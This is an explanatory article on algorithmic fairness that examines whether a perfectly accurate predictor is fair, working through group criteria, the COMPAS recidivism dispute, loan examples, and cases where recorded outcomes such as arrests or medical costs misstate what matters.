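# Is a Perfect Predictor Fair? The Premise That Matching the Actual Outcome Amounts to Fairness

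## Predictions, outcomes and the main group fairness criteria

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when automated predictions about people are fair to them, and it draws on computer science, law and philosophy. Much of the research concerns groups. A bank's or a court's predictions may differ between Black and white people, or between women and men, and researchers have proposed about a dozen statistical tests of whether such a difference is unfair. A recurring premise in arguments over which test to use is that a predictor whose forecasts always match what happens cannot be unfair. Nobody has such a predictor for loan repayment or crime, but writers use the idea to check the tests. They reason that if a perfect predictor would fail a test, something may be wrong with the test.

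### Predictors and decisions

A predictor takes recorded facts about a person and returns a forecast of some outcome, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Write Y for the outcome (1 if it occurs, 0 if not) and Ŷ for the yes-or-no forecast. Many predictors first produce a score R between 0 and 1, which users read as the probability that Y = 1. A threshold then turns the score into a forecast. For example, everyone who scores above 0.5 might get Ŷ = 1. A predictor can also be a questionnaire or a person's judgment, and Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that the same fairness criteria apply to these as to computer programs. A prediction can also concern the present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* counts a test for a disease the patient already has as a prediction.

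Predictions are distinct from the decisions based on them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, observe that in courts and hospitals the score usually goes to a human expert who decides what to do with it. The same kind of score can lead to opposite treatment. A defendant with a high risk score at a bail hearing may lose money or freedom. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, describes a tool in the US federal courts meant to direct risk-reduction efforts to high scorers, who may well regard this as a benefit. Hedden therefore assesses predictions and decisions separately, since a perfectly fair predictor can still serve nefarious ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other scholars resist separating them so sharply.

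The technical literature is also inconsistent about whether the criteria apply to predictions or decisions. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, state one criterion as a condition on the decision to grant a loan and the next as a condition on a predictor. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) writes the standard criteria with D, for decision, where most papers use Ŷ. The two symbols are interchangeable only if the prediction automatically determines the decision.

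### The COMPAS dispute

Most of the current debate goes back to the American case of COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its questionnaire covers matters such as prior arrests, employment and housing, but not race. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news outlet ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) called the tool biased against Black defendants. They opened with two people arrested for petty theft. A Black 18-year-old with a few juvenile misdemeanors scored 8 but had no new charges two years later, while a white 41-year-old with armed robbery convictions scored 3 and went on to commit grand theft.

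The statistical case is in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which followed 7,214 people from Broward County, Florida. The reporters took a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated any score above the "low" band (5 or more) as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their counts for the two largest groups give these rates:

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
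|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk score, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (44.9%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| Low score, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Reoffended, among those with a higher-risk score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |

ProPublica based its accusation on the first two rows. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered with figures of the kind in the last row, which showed that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that each side was right by its own measure. The measures conflict because reoffending was more common among the Black defendants in the data (51% against 39%). Kleinberg and colleagues proved that such conflicts disappear only when the groups' rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

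*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica had built its two-year dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate to 45.1% when it should have been 36.2%. The error affects the last row of the table and the 51% and 39% figures, but it has little effect on the first two rows, so the disparity ProPublica reported remains after the correction.

### The criteria

A group's base rate is the rate at which an outcome occurs in that group. If G denotes group membership and a and b are two groups, the base rate of group a is P(Y = 1 | G = a), the probability of the outcome given membership in a.

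Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires equal rates of positive predictions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

The idea behind the criterion is that if a positive prediction brings a loan or a job, the same percentage of applicants from each group should get it. The formula doesn't include Y, so whether the people with positive predictions go on to repay makes no difference to whether a predictor satisfies it. The criterion remains in use. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies it alongside equalized odds, as the two measures common where discrimination by race or gender is a concern.

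Equalized odds brings the outcome in. Hardt and colleagues, who introduced the criterion, ask that the prediction be independent of group membership once the outcome is fixed:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

For y = 1 this equalizes the true positive rate, the share of people with the outcome who were forecast to have it. For y = 0 it equalizes the false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome who were forecast to have it. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, so equalizing one equalizes the other. According to Hedden, the motivation is that people who behave the same way should on balance get the same predictions whatever their group. ProPublica's complaint was in effect that COMPAS violated equalized odds.

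The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people who lack the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly divides by the number of people with a positive prediction. The mistake matters because, on ProPublica's counts, that calculation gives 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants, so the disparity at the centre of the dispute runs slightly in the other direction.

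Equal opportunity is a relaxation that Hardt and colleagues propose for cases where Y = 1 is the advantaged outcome, such as repaying a loan. It keeps the condition for y = 1 and drops the one for y = 0, so people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group, with no requirement about people who would default. Which error harms the person being judged depends on how the outcome is coded. In lending, a positive prediction favors the applicant, and the harmful error is a false negative, which means refusing someone who would have repaid. With COMPAS, a positive prediction counts against the defendant, so the harmful error is a false positive.

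Predictive parity reverses the order of conditioning. It starts from the people with a positive prediction and asks how many of them turn out to have the outcome, a share known as the positive predictive value:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b)

Northpointe's defence appealed to this criterion. Calibration within groups extends the idea from yes-or-no forecasts to scores. Among people with score r, a share r should have the outcome, in every group:

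P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = b) = r

If a lender's model is calibrated and gives a hundred applicants from each group a score of 0.7, about seventy in each hundred should repay. Chouldechova uses a weaker version of calibration, which requires the share who repay to be the same across groups but not to match the score. Calibration and predictive parity have much the same rationale, which is that a prediction should be equally good evidence about a person whatever their group.

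Calibrated scores can still violate predictive parity. Suppose the lender approves everyone with a score above 0.5, and the approved applicants all score 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, 90% of approved applicants repay in the first group and 60% in the second, so predictive parity fails. Chouldechova traces such cases to differences between the groups' score distributions.

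Many papers use other names for these criteria. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026), for instance, calls demographic parity "independence", equalized odds "separation", and both predictive parity and calibration "sufficiency".

All of these criteria are what Hardt and colleagues call "oblivious", meaning that an auditor can check them with only the predictions or scores, the outcomes and the group labels. That is convenient when the model is a trade secret, as COMPAS is. It also means that two predictors with identical results will both pass or both fail, even if only one of them used race directly.

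### Two hundred loan applicants

Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. If it lent to all of them, 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay, so the base rates are 60% and 30%. We assume for now that these numbers are correct, even for people the bank never lends to, and that the bank approves exactly the applicants with a positive prediction.

A perfect predictor has Ŷ = Y for all 200 applicants. The bank approves the 60 applicants from group A and the 30 from group B who would repay, and refuses the other 40 from group A and 70 from group B, who would not. An ordinary predictor, by comparison, might give a positive forecast to 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups. The bank would then approve 56 people from group A (48 who repay and 8 who default) and 38 from group B (24 who repay and 14 who default).

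| Measure | Perfect: A | Perfect: B | Ordinary: A | Ordinary: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 60% | 30% | 56% | 38% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 100% | 100% | 86% | 63% |

The ordinary predictor meets equalized odds but not predictive parity, because when error rates are equal, the group in which a larger share of applicants would default also has a larger share of defaulters among those approved. The perfect predictor makes no errors in either group, so it meets equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity. It is also calibrated if it gives a score of 1 to applicants who will repay and 0 to the rest. It still fails demographic parity, because applicants from group A get loans at twice the rate of applicants from group B.

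### Three claims about the perfect predictor

People who say that a perfect predictor is fair may mean different things. The weak claim is that a perfect predictor is not unfair merely because its positive predictions differ between groups. On this view, the gap between the bank's 60 approvals and 30 does not by itself make the predictor unfair, though something else about it might. Hedden says nearly this, presuming that a difference in base rates would not by itself make a flawless predictor unfair.

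The strong claim is that no predictor can be fairer than a perfect one. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, propose a measure that makes this true. They assume that the true label is the label a person deserves, and they assign each person a benefit of Ŷ − Y + 1. A correct forecast is worth 1, an undeserved yes 2 and an undeserved no 0. Unfairness is the inequality of these benefits across people, calculated with indices that economists developed to measure income inequality. Under a perfect predictor, all 200 applicants have a benefit of 1, so unfairness is zero. Treating this result as evidence of fairness depends largely on the assumption that people deserve their true labels.

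Some statements fall between the weak claim and the claim that nothing could be fairer. For example, Hardt and colleagues write that the ideal predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome". This rejects the charge of discrimination in general, not just one specific charge.

The graded claim is that the more closely a predictor matches the outcome, the fairer it is, even if the match is imperfect. Hardt and colleagues come close to this claim when they remark that equalized odds is easier to achieve with a more accurate predictor, but meeting one criterion more easily is not the same as being fairer. In *Informational Richness and its Impact on Algorithmic Fairness*, Di Bello and Gong defend a related but more qualified claim. In their computer simulation, giving a predictor richer information about people usually improved both accuracy and predictive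 parity, but equality of error rates did not follow this pattern.

The graded claim implies the strong one, because no forecast is closer to the outcome than a perfect match. The strong claim in turn implies most of the weak claim, because it rules out saying that the bank's predictor would have been fairer if the approval rates had been equal. The reverse implications do not hold. A critic could accept that the gap in approvals is no objection by itself and still object to how group B came to have the lower repayment rate.

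The gap between the strong and graded claims is easier to miss, but the index that Speicher and colleagues use in their own example shows it. If only one of ten applicants would repay, a predictor that classifies all ten as non-repayers makes one error and gets an unfairness value of about 0.056. A predictor that classifies all ten as repayers makes nine errors but gets about 0.012, because nearly everyone receives the same undeserved benefit. Perfect prediction still has the lowest possible value, zero, but the index rates the less accurate of these two predictors as fairer.

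The weak claim is enough to deny that fairness always requires demographic parity. But a bank would need the graded claim to argue that its error-prone model is fairer than a competitor's because it is more accurate, and the case of the 60 and 30 perfectly predicted borrowers does not establish that claim.

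## The case that a perfect predictor is fair

### The argument from the ideal predictor

The best-known statement of the premise is the remark by Hardt and colleagues that the ideal predictor can hardly be called discriminatory, since it "represents the actual outcome". They made it while arguing against demographic parity, which rules out this predictor whenever the outcome is correlated with group membership. In steps, the argument is:

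1. In some populations the outcome is more common in one group than in another.
2. In such a population a perfect predictor makes positive predictions at different rates, so it violates demographic parity.
3. A perfect predictor is not unfair on that account, because its predictions simply match what happens.
4. So a predictor can violate demographic parity without being unfair, and fairness does not always require demographic parity.

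Step 1 is a matter of fact and step 2 is arithmetic, so anyone who thinks fairness always requires parity has to reject step 3. One possible case is enough to show that fairness doesn't always require parity, so it doesn't matter to the argument that nobody can predict loan repayment perfectly.

Hardt and colleagues support step 3 only with the clause about the actual outcome, but their account of equalized odds suggests their reasoning. Equalized odds lets a prediction depend on group membership only through the outcome, and the bank's perfect predictor meets this condition. The bank refuses exactly the applicants who would default, so a refused applicant from group B cannot point to anyone in group A who was also going to default and got a loan.

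Hedden makes only the weak claim that the argument needs, which is that an omniscient algorithm would "presumably" not be unfair simply because base rates differ. (Hedden's main argument against parity uses a different case, about coin flips, in which the predictor is not perfect.) The unfairness at issue is unfairness to individuals in virtue of their group membership. A predictor is unfair in this sense only if membership causes or explains how it treats someone. Hedden concedes in a footnote that this test is broad, since membership may cause some other trait that in turn causes the treatment. For example, if employers pay members of group B less and some of them default on loans as a result, group membership helps to explain the loan refusals even though every forecast is right. Hedden's test leaves open whether those refusals are unfair, so the "presumably" is needed.

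Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, uses the premise as a general test. In a footnote, Miconi recommends checking whether a perfect predictor would meet a proposed measure of fairness, and notes that equal prediction rates fail this check. Miconi calls the check "useful, if weak". It is weak because even a measure that only required the predictor to be right about at least one person in each group would pass.

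### The separate objection about careless selection

Hardt and colleagues also object that demographic parity lets a decision-maker choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. They credit this objection, like the first, to *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) by Dwork and colleagues. The bank could approve 45 applicants from group A who will all repay and 45 from group B drawn at random, of whom only 13 or 14 would repay. The approval rates match, so parity holds. Hardt and colleagues note that this can happen without ill will, when a lender has little data on one of the groups. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, gives a starker case, in which an employer interviews the best-qualified 10% of one group and the least-qualified 10% of the other.

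Dwork and colleagues give three examples of their own:

- An employer looks for people who studied economics, unaware that the most talented members of the minority tend to study something else.
- Someone deliberately selects unqualified members of a group in order to build a case against selecting from that group in future.
- An advertiser shows an ad to both groups at the same rate, but within one group picks people who are unlikely to want the product.

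Selection rates are equal in each example, and individuals still have an obvious grievance. None of the examples involves a perfect predictor.

Careless selection shows that parity is not sufficient for fairness, and the ideal predictor is supposed to show that it is not necessary. Kilbertus therefore calls parity both too weak and too strong. A defender of parity can fix the weakness by adding a condition. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) describes a method that moves predictions towards parity while treating people consistently with their rank within their own group. A bank that ranked applicants this way could approve the 45 most creditworthy people in each group. It would no longer be careless, but it would still refuse some people who would repay and lend to some who would not.

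### What equal approval rates cost

Suppose the bank knows exactly who will repay but has to approve the same percentage of each group, and that it chooses as well as it can within that limit. At a common approval rate of k%, with k between 30 and 60, the bank can give all its group A loans to people who will repay, but it has to refuse 60 − k of that group's 60 repayers. In group B it runs out of repayers after 30 loans and has to approve k − 30 people who will default. The number of wrong decisions is

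(60 − k) + (k − 30) = 30

whatever k is. Outside that range the total is higher.

| Approval rate in both groups | Wrong decisions in A | Wrong decisions in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 repayers refused | 10 repayers refused | 50 |
| 30% | 30 repayers refused | none | 30 |
| 45% | 15 repayers refused | 15 defaulters approved | 30 |
| 60% | none | 30 defaulters approved | 30 |
| 70% | 10 defaulters approved | 40 defaulters approved | 50 |

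Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the general result. If a predictor satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

Err(a) + Err(b) ≥ |P(Y = 1 | G = a) − P(Y = 1 | G = b)|

Within a group, the share of positive predictions can differ from the base rate only if the predictor gets some people wrong, so the difference is never larger than the group's error rate. Parity requires the same share in both groups. With base rates of 60% and 30%, the differences between that share and the two base rates must add up to at least 30 points, which means at least 30 errors when each group has 100 members. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of 15% or more. If the bank's approval rates may differ by up to 10 points, the minimum falls to 20 errors.

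The bound adds the groups' error rates, so it doesn't depend on the groups' sizes. Zhao and Gordon point out that the overall error rate can be low even when the smaller group's is high. With 1,000 applicants in group A and 100 in group B, the bank could approve 60% of each and make only 30 mistakes among 1,100 people, but all 30 would be in group B.

Equalizing approval rates would add 30 errors for a bank that would otherwise make none. The ordinary predictor described earlier already makes 40. If the bank has only that predictor's yes-or-no forecasts to go on, it would add the fewest errors, about 13, by refusing 18 of the 56 approved applicants in group A at random.

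Hardt and colleagues introduce the ideal predictor while objecting that parity reduces utility, and these calculations support that objection. But the calculations don't settle anything about fairness, because a defender of parity can agree that it causes 30 errors and still think it is worth adopting. The errors count against parity as a matter of fairness only if making them is unfair.

### Why a correct prediction might be a fair one

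One reason to think a perfect predictor is fair is that nobody can complain that it misjudged them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jamila, a loan applicant whose bank uses a model that learned to treat her name as a sign of risk because several Jamilas in the training data happened to default. If she is a good risk, she can complain that the model is wrong about her without comparing herself with anyone else. Under parity at a 45% approval rate, 15 people in group A could make this complaint.

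The complaint about being misjudged has less force against parity at a 60% approval rate, where all 30 errors are loans to people who will default. Those borrowers may end up worse off, with debts they can't pay, but some will be glad of the money, and the bank has not overestimated the risk of lending to any of them. So the complaint counts against parity mainly where parity leads the bank to refuse people who would repay, or where a mistake in a person's favor also harms them.

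Another argument relies on the principle that like cases should be treated alike. According to the encyclopedia, this principle cannot settle the COMPAS dispute, because ProPublica and Northpointe can each claim that their own criterion follows it. A perfect predictor satisfies both readings of the principle, because everyone with the same outcome gets the same score and everyone with the same score has the same outcome.

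Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, asks what each criterion would require if it had to hold for every possible way of dividing people into groups. Calibration would require perfect prediction, because some groups would contain only one person. The share of such a group with the outcome is either 0 or 1, so a calibrated score would have to be 0 or 1 as well. Equalized odds would require only that everyone with the same outcome get the same score, which Stewart points out is a much weaker ideal. A predictor of repayment could meet it by giving everybody the same score, or by giving all repayers one score and all defaulters a higher one. The perfect predictor therefore treats like cases alike, but so do some terrible predictors, and it differs from them in being accurate.

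Stewart then defends the strong claim that perfect prediction is "sufficient for fairness in assessment". It gets each individual's case right, and he finds it hard to see how it leaves any room for unfairness. If it leaves none, no predictor can be fairer. He compares it to the standard "one might expect on a biblical judgment day". But a judgment day is supposed to assess what people deserve. A predictor can perfectly forecast that someone will default after losing a job, even though that person has not obviously done anything to deserve a bad assessment. Stewart's claim also covers only assessments, so it doesn't imply that the bank treats people fairly when it acts on them.

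Stewart also doesn't think that calibration is enough to make imperfect scores fair. In his example, three Black defendants each get a score of 2/3 and two of them reoffend, while three white defendants each get 1/3 and one reoffends, so the scores are calibrated in both groups. But the Black defendant who doesn't reoffend has twice the score of the white defendants who don't, and Stewart accepts that this could be grounds for a complaint.

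Some writers add that accuracy and fairness point the same way even short of perfection. Hardt and colleagues argue that equalized odds gives decision-makers a reason to improve their models, because it shifts the cost of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to them. Miconi offers a mathematical reason. For a group with base rate p, the ratio of positive predictions to actual positives is

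P(Ŷ = 1) / P(Y = 1) = TPR + FPR × (1 − p) / p

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Miconi proposes equality of this ratio across groups as a fairness measure in its own right. The base rate enters only through the last term, which shrinks as false positives become rarer. For the bank's ordinary predictor, the ratio is 0.93 in group A and 1.27 in group B. If a better model cut the false positive rate from 20% to 2% in both groups, the ratios would be 0.81 and 0.85. Miconi concludes that more accurate predictors tend to reduce the conflict between fairness measures. That still falls short of the graded claim.

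### Eva's base-rate tracking

For Hardt and colleagues and for Hedden, a predictor may treat groups differently when their base rates differ. The philosopher Benjamin Eva holds that it must. In 2022 Eva proposed a criterion called base-rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates:

E(R | G = a) − E(R | G = b) = P(Y = 1 | G = a) − P(Y = 1 | G = b)

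Here E(R | G = a) is the average score in group a. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, splits the criterion into two requirements, that the average scores differ by no more than the base rates do and that they differ by no less. Only the second conflicts with parity. Eva gives the example of a pretrial setting in which women reoffend much less often than men but get similar predictions, and considers this manifestly unfair.

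According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eva's proposal rests on a "natural intuition" that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is in fact riskier. The encyclopedia suggests that not everyone shares this intuition, and cites an example from Frederick Schauer. Airports scan every passenger's bags, although some passengers are more likely than others to be carrying something forbidden. People tend to see this uniform procedure as fair, and extra checks on high-risk passengers as potentially unfair.

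Schauer's example shows that fairness can call for treating people the same when their risks differ. It is weaker as an objection to Eva, because Eva's criterion applies to scores, and an airport can scan every bag without rating all passengers as equally risky. The example also depends on the staff not knowing exactly which bags contain weapons. If they knew, there would be no point in scanning the others, and few people would think it unfair to stop only the passengers carrying weapons.

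A perfect predictor always satisfies base-rate tracking, since its average score in each group is the base rate. Much cruder predictors also satisfy it, such as one that the bank uses to score everyone in group A at 0.6 and everyone in group B at 0.3, or at 0.5 and 0.2. Eva proposes the criterion only as a necessary condition of fairness, so these cases don't refute it, but they do show that accepting it is far from enough to establish the strong claim. Eva's view supports the weak claim and adds that a predictor without the gap between the groups' scores would be unfair.

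A perfect predictor meets both this criterion and equalized odds, but Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that the two conflict in all but trivial cases. The bank's ordinary predictor is an example, if we count its forecasts as scores of 1 and 0. It meets equalized odds, but its approval rates differ by 18 points between the groups, while the base rates differ by 30.

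A tool that gives a disadvantaged group higher risk scores can also violate base-rate tracking. Using ProPublica's counts, Miconi calculates that COMPAS rated 58.8% of Black defendants and 34.8% of white defendants as higher-risk, a gap of 24 points. The groups' reoffending rates in the same uncorrected data differ by only 12 points. *Reevaluating COMPAS*, which measures the tool's departure from base-rate tracking in four ways, also finds significant deviations. Someone can therefore accept that a perfect predictor would have rated the two groups differently and still object that COMPAS exaggerated the difference.

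### The premise in later work

Later writers often reuse the premise in passing. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) contrasts equalized odds and equal accuracy with demographic parity because the first two do not "eliminate the perfect predictor". *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) concludes that imposing parity in its example of a lender with two groups of applicants "means choosing the wrong model". Both remarks make sense as points about accuracy, but as points about fairness they depend on step 3 of the argument.

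Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, give more of the reasoning. They used health records to predict which hospital patients would die and which would have a prolonged stay, and they reject parity for such tasks because it excludes the ideal predictor when the outcome is correlated with a sensitive attribute. They assume that a patient's expected benefit from a prediction is

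1 − α₀ × P(false positive) − α₁ × P(false negative)

where α₀ and α₁ are the costs of the two errors. A missed risk can leave a disease untreated, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment with side effects. On this formula a perfect predictor gives every patient the maximum benefit of 1. Pfohl and colleagues want predictions to produce as much benefit as possible and to distribute it equally across groups, and a perfect predictor does both, so their assumptions make the strong claim true.

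Medicine suits the premise better than lending does, because an error in either direction can hurt the patient. Pfohl and colleagues nevertheless admit that their formula oversimplifies, because hospitals have limited capacity to act on predictions and past discrimination may have distorted the recorded outcomes. If it has, predicting those outcomes more accurately could make things worse.

Kilbertus illustrates the premise with admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Within each department, women's rate was slightly higher than men's. If that explanation makes the overall gap legitimate, parity would forbid what Kilbertus calls the "optimal and arguably fair" predictor. But Kilbertus hopes readers feel uncomfortable with this verdict, since some departments may have been hostile to women and discouraged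 them from applying.

*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) allows for this worry by limiting its claim. The paper says it is "not intuitive why we should rule out the perfect predictor" in cases where the dependence between outcome and group is "unobjectionable". Hardt and colleagues' sentence has no such condition. Adding it makes step 3 easier to accept, but the argument then no longer covers a bank whose applicants repay at different rates for objectionable reasons.

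## When the recorded outcome is not what the decision is about

The argument from the ideal predictor assumes that Y, the "actual outcome" Hardt and colleagues appeal to, is what the decision-maker wants to know. The objection from measurement is that in most datasets Y is a stand-in that is easier to record. ProPublica wanted to know which defendants committed new crimes, but used new arrests. Universities want students who will succeed, but *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) notes that a model would have to predict something more concrete, such as graduating within six years. A predictor could match such records for every person and still be wrong about who commits crimes or does well at university.

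### Construct, observed and decision spaces

Much of the vocabulary for this objection comes from *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016). It describes decision-making using three "spaces", each a set of descriptions of people with a measure of how different any two people are. The construct space contains the qualities a decision-maker would ideally use, such as a college applicant's grit. The observed space contains what someone has measured, such as the applicant's score on a survey about grit. The decision space contains the decisions, such as admission or rejection.

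Friedler and colleagues define an algorithm as fair if people who are close together in the construct space get similar decisions. But the algorithm has access only to the observed space, so nobody can tell whether it is fair without assuming something about the construct space. Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions that people make, often without stating them.

"What you see is what you get" is the assumption that measurement roughly preserves the distances between people. For any two people p and q, and some small error ε,

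|d_construct(p, q) − d_observed(p, q)| ≤ ε

A college that makes this assumption believes that some combination of grades and test scores correctly compares its applicants' abilities.

"We're all equal" is the assumption that all groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space. A college that makes this assumption will attribute a gap in average test scores to the tests. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, function differently for African-American test-takers. They use the term "structural bias" for measurement that distorts differences between groups more than differences within them. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, call this "measurement bias", because people also use "structural bias" informally. They use a separate term, "life's bias", for circumstances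 that make people's abilities themselves unequal.

Each assumption supports a different kind of algorithm. If what you see is what you get, it is fair to treat people similarly when they look similar in the data. If all groups are equal, an algorithm avoids discrimination by giving every group the same decisions overall. Friedler and colleagues also show that if the groups do differ, equalizing decisions between them gives the group that is better at the task worse decisions than its abilities warrant.

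Most of their constructs are qualities that help to predict an outcome, such as a propensity to commit crime. Yeom and Tschantz apply the same distinction to the outcome itself, writing Y′ for the outcome that matters and Y for the recorded one. The assumption "what you see is what you get" means that Y′ = Y, and "we're all equal" means that Y′ is independent of group membership. A perfect predictor in the usual sense has Ŷ = Y, but only "what you see is what you get" guarantees that Ŷ = Y′ as well.

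### Predicting arrest instead of crime

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 200 people in each group will commit a crime. Police arrest 60% of the offenders in group A but only 30% of those in group B, and never arrest an innocent person. A perfect predictor of arrest flags 120 people in group A and 60 in group B. A perfect predictor of crime flags 200 in each group. The table shows how both predictors perform when checked against arrests and against crimes.

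| Predictor | Checked against | True positive rate: A | True positive rate: B | False positive rate: A | False positive rate: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect for arrest | Arrests | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Perfect for arrest | Crimes | 60% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Perfect for crime | Arrests | 100% | 100% | 9% | 15% |
| Perfect for crime | Crimes | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The predictor of arrest satisfies equalized odds for arrest and violates it for crime. It also shows what Yeom and Tschantz call disparity amplification, in which the gap between the groups' predictions is larger than the gap in Y′. Here the predictions differ by 6 percentage points, while the crime rates are equal. Yeom and Tschantz prove that equalized odds rules out amplification if Y′ = Y, but not otherwise.

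Everyone flagged in group A went on to commit a crime, so the predictor did not misjudge them. They can still complain that offenders in group B were half as likely to be flagged for the same conduct. This predictor treats like cases alike, an apparent advantage of perfect prediction, only if "like" means having the same arrest record.

In practice, nobody can foresee which offenders the police will catch, and this can make the disparity worse. Suppose a predictor's only inputs are who will commit a crime and how often police arrest offenders in each group. It would score offenders in group A at 0.6, offenders in group B at 0.3 and everyone else at 0. These scores are calibrated for arrest. If a court detains everyone who scores above 0.5, it will detain all 200 offenders in group A and none in group B.

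Castro, in *Just Machines*, gives a similar example in which a court wants to release only defendants who won't reoffend before trial. In its data, people with many past arrests are more likely to be arrested again, so it releases those with few. Castro points out that Black and white Americans commit many types of crime at similar rates, but police arrest Black people for them much more often. This disparity affects both the past arrests the court uses to make its predictions and the later arrests it uses to check them. The rule can therefore look accurate because the same policing produced both.

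The COMPAS figures have the same weakness. On ProPublica's uncorrected counts, 63.0% of Black defendants and 59.1% of white defendants with a higher-risk score had a new arrest. The other white defendants in this group numbered 349. If 33 of them had reoffended without being caught, and police had caught every Black defendant who reoffended, the reoffending rates of the two higher-risk groups would be equal. If more than 33 had, a higher-risk score would have been a stronger sign of crime for white defendants than for Black ones. Nobody knows the real number, so Northpointe's defence shows only that the scores were about equally reliable as forecasts of arrest.

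### Medical cost and medical need

The best-known real case is from American health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for programs offering extra attention from nurses and more appointments. They had the scores, insurance claims and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm didn't use race. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care in the coming year.

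The score was well calibrated as a forecast of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia. These gaps arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the lower spending to barriers such as transport and childcare, patients' distrust of doctors, and the way doctors treat Black patients. They conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health", so better cost forecasts would not have solved the problem.

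To estimate the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no algorithm would know in advance. The researchers also trained three new algorithms, each to predict a different outcome. Among the patients each one ranked highest, the Black share was 14.1% for total cost, 21.0% for the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% for active chronic conditions. Changing the predicted outcome therefore made a large difference, but a much smaller one than the widely quoted 46.5% suggests.

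A faulty label is not always a reason for demographic parity. In this case, Black patients in the sample had 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients on average, but their care cost only 12% more. So the groups were not equal in need, and the cost data understated the difference. Parity would have lowered the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to about 12%, their share of the sample, when it should have been raised.

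The case also falls outside Yeom and Tschantz's definition of amplification, which covers only gaps that are too large. The algorithm made a real difference between the groups look too small.

After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company changed only the model's label, to one that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

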